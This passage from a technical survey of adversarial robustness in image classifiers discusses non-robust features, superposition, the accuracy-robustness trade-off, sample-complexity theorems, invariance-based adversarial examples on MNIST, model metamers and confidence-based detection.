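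The attack in this model has a larger effect than an invisible change to a photograph of a panda. A typical attacked input in the example is about 3.5 million times more likely to belong to the opposite class than to its original one, so an ideal observer would change its answer too. If that observer supplies the true labels, the best classifier makes no errors under the error-region definition. The conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because attacked inputs are scored against their original labels. The model fits photographs only if people judge them mainly by strong features while networks also use weak ones.

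Some experiments suggest this is so. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, but adversarial training did not. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

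Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images contain fragile patterns that are useful in the same way. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its label, either +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

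Their main experiment has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, and add a small perturbation that makes the network give that answer.
3. Relabel the altered image with the target, although to a person it still shows its original class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

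They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the original class, such as relabelling every dog "cat". The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
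| Altered images, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence, despite its lower scores. Under that rule, the visible content of a training image predicts its new label perfectly, but a network that learned to label dogs as cats would get the clean test images wrong. Much of the new network's accuracy must therefore come from what it learned from the perturbations. With random targets, a little information about the correct class can leak through robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's measurement of a small effect of this kind.

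They also did the reverse and made a training set that contains mainly robust features. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last hidden layer. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had good clean and robust accuracy on the original test set. When they used a standard network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the training data alone can therefore make a network more robust.

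Fragile features also help explain why perturbations carry over between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

Data and features don't fully explain vulnerability, although *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes this account as attributing it purely to them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, but argue that useful fragile features are enough for it to persist unless training discourages their use.

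### How wrong labels can teach right answers

A linear classifier with two classes shows how a network can learn from mislabelled images. If the weights start at zero, training builds the weight vector w by adding multiples of the images in one class and subtracting multiples of the images in the other. The most efficient perturbation towards a target t (+1 or −1) is a small multiple of t·w, so every perturbation contains a compressed summary of the whole training set.

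Suppose a second classifier trains on N altered images with random targets. Its first update adds up the altered images, each multiplied by its target. The original images have random signs in this sum, so their total grows only in proportion to √N. The perturbations all point in the same direction, because t·t·w equals w, so their total grows in proportion to N. With enough images, the second classifier's weights point in nearly the same direction as the first's, even though its labels were unrelated to what the images show.

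Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this for nonlinear networks. They showed that a one-step perturbation is parallel to a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder of limited size. They also gave conditions under which a network trained on mislabelled perturbed images gives the same answer as one trained on the clean images. These conditions hold for inputs far enough from the decision boundaries of two simplified classifiers that agree with each other, and are easier to meet when the inputs have more dimensions.

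Unlike an earlier theory, which required all training images to be perpendicular to one another, this one allows any data. But it assumes two classes and a hidden layer so wide that its weights hardly change during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, although a width of about 100 was enough in the researchers' tests on Gaussian data. The theorem explains how this kind of learning can happen, but it doesn't cover the networks that Ilyas and colleagues used, because deep image classifiers usually change their internal features a great deal during training.

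### Interference between features

Another possible explanation for the same experiments is how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if it assigns them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This works well when only a few features are active at a time, because they interfere little with each other. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attackers exploit this interference.

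Suppose a target feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of each of 50 other features, and the network ignores readings of the target below 0.3. An ordinary image that fully activates two of the 50 adds only 0.2 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, and the network responds as though the target were present. The perturbation looks like noise because it combines many features unrelated to the target.

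Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how rare the features were in the training data across 30 models, because rarer features encourage superposition. They then attacked each model with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input and measured the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference in the standard model was twice that in the robust one.

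For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so not every kind of attack causes a large increase there.

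The evidence from the small models is causal, because Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition and observed the effect, but those models reconstruct their inputs rather than classify images. The ResNet18 evidence is weaker, because nobody knows how to change superposition in a real network while leaving everything else the same. The ResNet18 evidence also fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that has discarded its fragile features has fewer features to store.

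The two accounts are compatible. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image result by proposing that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. The accounts differ on whether the fragile patterns are already in the data or whether a network can make sturdy patterns fragile by crowding them together in superposition. If crowding is the main cause, a robust network can represent fewer features, because it cannot rely on superposition.

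### Natural error and boundary error

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues made the trade-off between accuracy and robustness explicit in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced the TRADES loss. They split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would label differently after some perturbation within the budget. The standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%, so nearly all its robust error comes from images it labels correctly when they are unperturbed.

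TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the largest difference an attack can find between the network's probabilities for the clean image and for a perturbed one. This term doesn't use the true label, so it only penalizes changes in the network's output. A coefficient controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability.

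One of the paper's examples shows how sharply accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input is within ε of the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Its robust error is therefore 50%, half that of the perfect classifier.

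The two errors conflict in the example because the allowed perturbation is large enough to change the true label. The split is arithmetic and holds for any classifier and any data, so we can't infer from it whether the two errors have to conflict on photographs.

### Whether the conflict is necessary

Early measurements seemed to show that accuracy and robustness conflict in practice. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be fooled by smaller perturbations. Its fitted curve for the l-infinity norm implies that the perturbation needed shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The study suggests that a network that learns to separate similar dog breeds also becomes more sensitive to small changes. The comparison covered only existing networks, so a different training method could still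 produce one that is both accurate and robust.

Real images are far enough apart for such a network to exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images from different classes in standard datasets are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the usual limit on perturbation size. A classifier that gives any input the label of the nearest image in the dataset would therefore be perfectly robust on those images. A perturbed image is at most ε from its original and more than ε from every image of another class, so the nearest image still has the correct label.

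This argument covers only the images in the dataset, and new images are harder. Inputs sampled from the model by Tsipras and colleagues would also be well separated, since two with opposite labels typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, and the perturbation budget is only 0.06. Yet no classifier for that problem can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs. Separation between known images therefore doesn't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Human vision is better evidence against such a conflict, though Tsipras and colleagues note that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

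Nakkiran proposed that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy suffers because the available classifiers are not complex enough. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studied the opposite extreme, where the classifier can divide the input space in any way. It compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean data, with the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack.

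They proved that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision boundaries is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. These are the best possible rates. An earlier bound used ε to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, that power of ε is about 0.999, so a smaller budget would hardly have improved the earlier bound.

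The theorem assumes that two classes have smoothly varying probability densities, and that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Under these assumptions, adversarial training with a small perturbation budget moves an unrestricted classifier's boundary only a short distance from the Bayes boundary. The theorem limits only this distance, so a small shift can still greatly reduce accuracy if many inputs are near the boundary. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, an attack that moves each weak feature by only 0.06 reverses nearly all predictions based on their average. The constants in the bound can also grow with the number of input values.

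Morris and colleagues extended the theorem to finite training sets, but their proof requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). For CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget, this number has more than 6,900 digits. The result for unlimited data is good evidence that a flexible enough classifier can in principle be both robust and accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn such a classifier from a realistic number of images.

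### How much data robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can require many more samples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier. Its main example has two classes of normally distributed inputs with opposite mean vectors. For instance, each input might have 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and noise with a standard deviation of 5.

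A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get the weights of a linear classifier. A single training input gives over 99.9% clean accuracy, because small amounts of evidence from 10,000 values add up. But the weights are also very noisy, and an attacker can exploit the noise in every weight. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is close to 0%. It rises to about 29% with four training inputs and 99.6% with ten, as the noise averages out.

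A better algorithm can't entirely remove the need for extra data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in their model the number of samples needed for robust learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, while one sample is always enough for ordinary learning. They found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets.

Conclusions from Gaussian data should be checked on images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian problem where a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate on clean data even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, whose perturbations leave almost all the training data mislabelled. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 do not have this property.

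Eight years later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved what looks like the opposite. They worked in the standard theory of learning, which asks how many samples guarantee a low error rate on every possible data distribution. The answer depends on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Let v be the VC dimension, τ the target error rate and q the allowed probability of failure. If some classifier in the family makes no errors under attack, a constant times

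(v + ln(1/q)) / τ

samples are enough for robust learning. Ordinary learning has the same requirement up to a constant factor. The requirements also match when every classifier in the family makes errors, with τ² in place of τ and with τ measuring the error above that of the best classifier. The result holds for any set of allowed perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that independent work had reached the error-free case slightly earlier. Previous bounds could be exponentially larger.

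For every subset of the training set, the method picks the classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors on that subset under attack. It then takes a majority vote of these classifiers. In the error-free case, the proof counts the examples that the vote would get wrong under attack if they were left out of training.

1. Suppose there are k such examples, and fix a perturbation that causes each error. At least half of the classifiers trained without a given example are wrong on its perturbation, or at least a quarter of all the classifiers.
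2. It follows that at least a sixteenth of all the classifiers are wrong on at least k/5 of these perturbations.
3. The VC dimension limits the number of different patterns of errors, so some pattern with at least k/5 errors must be fairly common.
4. But a classifier is always right on perturbations of the examples it trained on. It can produce this pattern only if its subset omits all of those k/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−k/5) of subsets do.

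If k were large, steps 3 and 4 would contradict each other. The calculation shows that k is at most 60v for a training set of any size, so the share of such examples shrinks as the training set grows.

The two results are compatible because Schmidt and colleagues fixed one distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually easy, while Hanneke and Shaeiri compared sample requirements on the hardest distributions. Linear classifiers on 10,000 values have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the general formula gives a requirement of roughly a million samples for a 1% error rate. In the Gaussian example, ordinary learning needed one sample and robust learning about ten, both far below the worst-case requirement.

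Robust image classifiers remain computationally hard to train despite the 2026 theorem. The number of subsets doubles with every added training example, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors under attack is already hard for a single neural network. Photographs may also be more like the Gaussian example than like the hardest distributions, in which case robust learning would still need more data. But the theorem rules out a general law that robust learning needs more data on the hardest problems. Its method also suggests a practical direction, which is to combine many adversarially trained classifiers.

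### Attacks that preserve the true label

In both the strips and the model by Tsipras and colleagues, some perturbations change only the classifier's answer, while others also change which label is correct or most likely. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separated the two in a setting where the true rule is known. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true rule's score exactly the same.

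They defined three error rates. Robust error allows any perturbation within the budget. Consistent robust error allows only those that preserve the true score. Consistent boundary error has the same restriction but counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack.

Suppose the true rule is linear with weights w∗, and the classifier has learned the weights w. A perturbation preserves the true score only if it is perpendicular to w∗. The attacker can therefore exploit only the part of w that is perpendicular to w∗, written w⊥. In the l2 norm, a consistent attack on an input x exists if and only if

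ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

The formula for an unrestricted attack uses the full length of w in place of the length of w⊥. If the cosine of the angle between w and w∗ is 0.5, a consistent attack must be 1.15 times as long as an unrestricted one. If the cosine is 0.99, it must be 7.1 times as long. If the two vectors point in the same direction, no consistent attack exists, but an unrestricted attack can still cross the boundary, and every answer it changes is correct under the true rule.

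In high dimensions, even a slight misalignment between the learned and true weights makes a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. For d-dimensional Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, a consistent attack typically needs an l2 perturbation of around 1/√d of the input's length, as in the theorems about random networks. If the perturbation budget stays fixed while d grows, nearly every input becomes vulnerable unless the alignment is perfect. When the number of training samples is only proportional to d and the true weights can take any value, even the best possible learner has some misalignment, so some vulnerability to consistent attacks is unavoidable. Sparse or discrete true weights can be an exception, because a learner with enough samples may recover them exactly.

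Requiring a perturbation to preserve the true score exactly is stricter than requiring it to preserve the true label. A perturbation that makes a clear "cat" slightly less clear preserves the label but not the score. The consistent error therefore gives a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error gives an upper bound.

Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated that all three errors fall as the number of training samples per dimension rises, and that consistent robust error falls faster than ordinary robust error. The effect of adding parameters depends on the type of error and on how many parameters the model already has. In these linear models, more data mainly removes errors attributable to the classifier itself, so a growing share of the remaining robust error comes from perturbations that change the true score.

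## From 2018: classifiers that ignore changes they should notice

Fragile features help explain why a classifier reacts to changes that people don't see. From 2018, researchers also studied the opposite error, in which people see a different object but the classifier's answer stays the same. The usual way of reducing the first error can increase the second.

### Replacing what an image shows

An ordinary network discards information at each layer, so nobody can run it backwards to list the images that share an output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that discards nothing until its last step. Each layer has an exact inverse, so the network turns the d numbers in an image into d other numbers from which it can recover the image. The first C of these are the scores for the C classes. The softmax uses only these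 scores and ignores the rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 1,000 classes, would have 149,528 nuisance variables.

They made new images in three steps.

1. Run image A through the network and keep its scores.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join A's scores to B's nuisance variables and run the network backwards.

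The resulting image looks like B to a person, but it has exactly A's scores, so the network gives it the same label and confidence as A. On ImageNet, all 1,000 probabilities stay the same. The network is about as accurate as ordinary ones, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet18. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet152 by adjusting one image until its scores nearly matched those of another, and found the same failure.

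A classifier can have this flaw and still pass every ordinary test. For example, a classifier for the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, could ignore the last coordinate and answer "outer" if the length of the other 499 exceeds 1.15. The last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere is typically about 0.045, so leaving it out reduces the length by only about 0.001. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that such a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy. But if a point on the inner sphere has a last coordinate of 0, raising that coordinate to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output.

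### Why ordinary training permits this

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give the true label. An image often contains several clues to its class, such as shape and texture. If texture alone predicts the training labels, a network that uses only texture can bring the loss close to zero, and minimising the loss further then does little to make the network use shape as well.

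Jacobsen and colleagues expressed this in terms of mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. Their network loses no information, so the scores z_s and the nuisance variables z_n together contain everything the image x reveals about its label:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information z_n adds about the label when z_s is already known. Cross-entropy training increases I(y; z_s). When I(y; z_s) reaches its maximum, the last term is zero, but z_n alone may still predict the label because it can hold a second copy of the same information. This happened on MNIST, where a separate classifier trained on only the nuisance variables z_n had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own scores.

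Their alternative, the independence cross-entropy loss, trains one network to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trains the main network to classify correctly from the scores while making the other network fail. They proved that the scores then contain all the label information in an altered image, under three assumptions: the nuisance variables contain no information about the label, the alteration doesn't add any to them, and it doesn't create label information that is available only from the scores and nuisance variables together.

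After this training, swapping nuisance variables changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The separate classifier's error rate rose to 27.7%, still far below the roughly 90% expected from guessing. The nuisance variables therefore still contained a lot of information about the digit, and the theorem's first assumption did not hold exactly.

The researchers also tested the new loss on handwritten digits with an added clue. Each training image had one extra pixel whose position revealed the label, while the test images were ordinary digits without it. The invertible network misclassified 57% of the test digits when trained with cross-entropy and 35% when trained with the new loss. When the clue was a background texture, shuffled between classes at test time, the error rates were 74% with cross-entropy and 60% with the new loss.

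### Two labels in one ball

These images can be any distance from the originals. If the distance is small, ignoring the change conflicts directly with the usual goal of robust training.

Suppose images a and b have different true labels and are a distance r apart. A ball of radius r or more around either image contains the other. If a classifier keeps one label throughout that ball, it gives both images the same label, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

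This holds for every classifier and every measure of distance. It suggests choosing a budget smaller than ε*(x), the distance from an image x to the nearest image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues showed that this doesn't remove the other error when the norm doesn't match human judgement. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image x₁ has the same label as x but is at least as far from x as x₂, the nearest image with a different label.

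- If the budget is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. The classifier can meet the robustness goal and still get x₁ wrong, although people see the same object.
- If the budget is ε*(x) or more, the ball contains x₂. A classifier that is correct on x and meets the goal must get x₂ wrong.

In the earlier example, the image with a pineapple in place of the goldfinch and the noisy image in which the bird is still visible are both at an l2 distance of 19 from the original. Any budget large enough to cover the noisy image therefore also requires the classifier to label the pineapple "goldfinch".

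The theorem assumes that an oracle exists, that the distance is misaligned with it, and that the classifier is only required to keep its label constant within a fixed distance. It doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the two errors, since a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither. But a test that allowed large perturbations would count some of that classifier's correct answers as failures.

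A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one example of each class, a classifier could label any image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we set the distance to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others. An imperfect distance could still be more useful than a norm.

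Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes dropping the limit on perturbation size and testing every kind of change that preserves the true label, including rotation and blur. These tests would cover images like x₁ but not x₂, where the true label changes, so Borji's separate proposal to test accuracy on a wider range of inputs is also needed.

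### Redrawn digits

To test for the conflict, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit. Their algorithm searched the training set for a similar image of another digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then either copied over as few pixels as possible or moved every pixel towards the other image by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

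Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. Copying pixels succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, changing 26 pixels on average. The automatic l-infinity attack succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Hand editing at 0.4 succeeded on 88%, so the algorithm missed many possible alterations.

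The table shows how often four networks' labels for altered digits matched the new labels people had given them. Binary-ABS is a generative classifier that first turns each pixel black or white.

| Network | Unaltered digits | Few pixels changed | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
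| Adversarial training, l2 budget 2 | 99% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All the defended networks did worse than the undefended one. The l-infinity columns are based on few images, because most of those alterations did not change people's answers. Some of the alterations are larger than a defence was designed for, but the second network's 0% is for changes within the limit its defence was designed for.

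Tramèr and colleagues then trained a series of networks with different budgets and found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even a network trained at the cautious budget of 0.2, which had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, was worse than an undefended network at noticing alterations of 0.3 and above.

### A proof of the wrong answer

One of the networks tested has a certificate, computed by bounding its scores over all allowed perturbations. The certificate guarantees that for 87% of MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters the network's correct answer. On the 100 digits altered automatically within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had relabelled 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited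 ones, so these agreement rates are what would be expected from a network that keeps its original answer even when people change theirs.

The proof is correct, but it concerns only the network's answer. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1), and the input is a pure black-and-white 3. Changing pixels by up to 0.4 can't push any of them past the halfway point, so the rounded image and the answer provably stay the same. An attacker can still draw the missing strokes of an 8 in grey at a brightness of 0.4. People see an 8 with some faint strokes, but the classifier rounds those strokes to black and answers "3".

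The 87% is therefore a guarantee under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the answer with the original label. The error-region definition counts an answer of "3" for this picture as a mistake, and the certificate does not protect against it.

### Features more robust than the true concept

Networks like these are still 99% accurate on ordinary digits, and Tramèr and colleagues give two conditions that make this possible. The dataset must lack images such as the half-redrawn 3, so that training never penalises the network for getting them wrong. It must also contain what Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature, which predicts the label and is harder to change than the concept people use.

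In the formal model, each example has a true label of +1 or −1 and two features. People read the label from the first feature, x₁, which equals half the label (+0.5 or −0.5). The second feature, x₂, is always +1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ is almost unrelated to the label and might match it 50.5% of the time. But whoever assembles a dataset removes unusual examples, and x₂ might match the label in 99% of the examples that remain.

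A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is 99% accurate on this dataset, even against an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.99, because no such attack can change the sign of x₂. However, an attacker needs a budget of only slightly more than 0.5 to change the sign of x₁, so at 0.99 the attacker can always make the true label differ from the classifier's answer. The classifier's robust accuracy is 99% when measured against the original labels and 0% against the true ones.

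The model also contains many weak features like those of Tsipras and colleagues. The classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy uses both x₁ and these weak features, and tiny changes to the weak features can reverse its prediction. The same dataset can therefore lead to either error, depending on whether the classifier is trained for accuracy alone or for robustness to large perturbations.

MNIST seems to contain overly robust features. One may be the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset but presumably not in handwriting generally. If designers know that a feature shouldn't matter, they can vary it at random during training. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but at large perturbation budgets they still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

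### Images that only the network recognises

The redrawn digits were made by changing a real image toward another class. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a more open search on many networks. They started from noise and looked for model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activity as a reference image at a chosen stage of a network. In the study of perception, a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks the same to an observer.

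Feather and colleagues adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced the same activity as a reference image at a chosen stage of the network, and kept the result only if the network also gave it the reference image's label. People then chose which of 16 categories each of these metamers belonged to. They usually recognised metamers matched at early stages, but did little better than guessing for the last stages of all ten standard vision networks, where many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training on labels can't be the only cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise.

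Most of these late-stage metamers are unrecognisable to people, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, which requires people to see a different object. They are closer to the fooling images of 2014, but they also match the network's response to a particular photograph.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a network's metamers, and their success rates correlated closely with people's. Each network is therefore insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that people recognise images more easily when they are optimised for several networks at once, which is expected if the networks' peculiarities partly cancel out.

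Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, but training with random noise did not. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. Robust accuracy therefore does not reliably show which differences a network ignores.

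This benefit of adversarial training is compatible with the MNIST results because the tests measure different things. A metamer has to match the activity of a whole layer, whereas a redrawn digit only has to keep the same final label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that their theorem applies only to final labels, not to internal layers. The perturbations allowed on MNIST were also large enough to turn one digit into another.

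*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) treats the search for changes a network ignores as the reverse of the search for adversarial perturbations. Its method, which needs no gradients, finds ignored changes by holding one unit's activity steady while changing the rest of the representation as much as possible. To find an adversarial perturbation, it changes the unit's activity as much as possible while changing the image as little as possible.

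### Training against both errors

If adversarial training fixes one error, training on redrawn images might fix the other. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), using 500 automatically altered digits that ten people relabelled. The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits, on digits perturbed by PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3, and on digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand.

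| Training | Unaltered | PGD attacks | Redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on redrawn digits afterwards undid much of the protection against PGD. Training on both at once gave a better compromise, although the ordinary network remained the best on redrawn digits. The results fluctuated during training, and at one point the network reached 87% on PGD attacks and 76% on redrawn digits. Those figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose that point after seeing the results, and each attack test used only 100 images. Still, they suggest that much of the loss in the second row of the table is avoidable.

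Retraining required human labels. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels assigned by the algorithm, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. Collecting human labels for every altered image would be impractical on a large dataset.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, used substitutes for human labels on CIFAR-10. They doubled the usual perturbation budget to 16/255, where some perturbations change what people see and others don't. For the largest perturbations, their method alternates between two training steps. The first keeps the attacked image close to the original on a learned measure of visual similarity, and trains the network to keep its prediction. The second attacks the image without that similarity constraint and trains the network towards a mixture of its outputs for the original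 and for an even more heavily altered version, so its prediction can change with the image.

They report better robustness than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. But the second kind of step uses the network's own output as a stand-in for human judgement. The main tests also measure robustness to perturbations that should preserve the label, so better scores don't show that the network changes its prediction when the correct label changes.

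### Whether the budgets for photographs are too small to matter

The strongest evidence for the conflict comes from MNIST at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, roughly a tenth as large. Addepalli and colleagues say that changes of this size are imperceptible and don't change the true label. If they are right, the basic conflict doesn't arise at the standard budget. Tramèr and colleagues, who chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations, concede that there is little sign of the conflict in photographs so far.

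At larger budgets, the conflict does occur in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite a 16/255 pattern that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. In tests by Addepalli and colleagues, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to training images such as a frog that an attack has altered to look partly like a deer but that is still labeled "frog".

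A small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues tests the objection at 8/255, the standard budget. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so this budget doesn't always preserve the label. The attacks were made against a highly robust network, and adversarial images for such networks tend to look more like the wrong class than those for ordinary networks.

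An altered image that no longer fits its label may just be unclear, though, and the conflict arises only if people would assign the image to another class. In that case, a network can count as robust on the original image only by mislabelling the altered one. The images in the study also all come from cases where the network changed its answer, which may sometimes have been correct. They show that label-changing perturbations exist within the budget, but not how often robust networks ignore them. To measure that, people would have to label altered photographs on which the networks kept their original answers.

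## From 2018: whether confidence can expose a manipulated input

A classifier could pass an image to a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold. An attacker would then need an image that the network gets wrong with high confidence. This defence works only if the network has low confidence on images that it mislabels or has no basis for classifying, and the unrecognisable images of 2014 had already cast doubt on that. From 2018, researchers proved limits on the defence and tested ways to repair it.

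### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units and other piecewise linear parts, as most image classifiers were at the time. They proved that for almost any input x, multiplying x by larger and larger numbers pushes the network's confidence in some class towards 100%.

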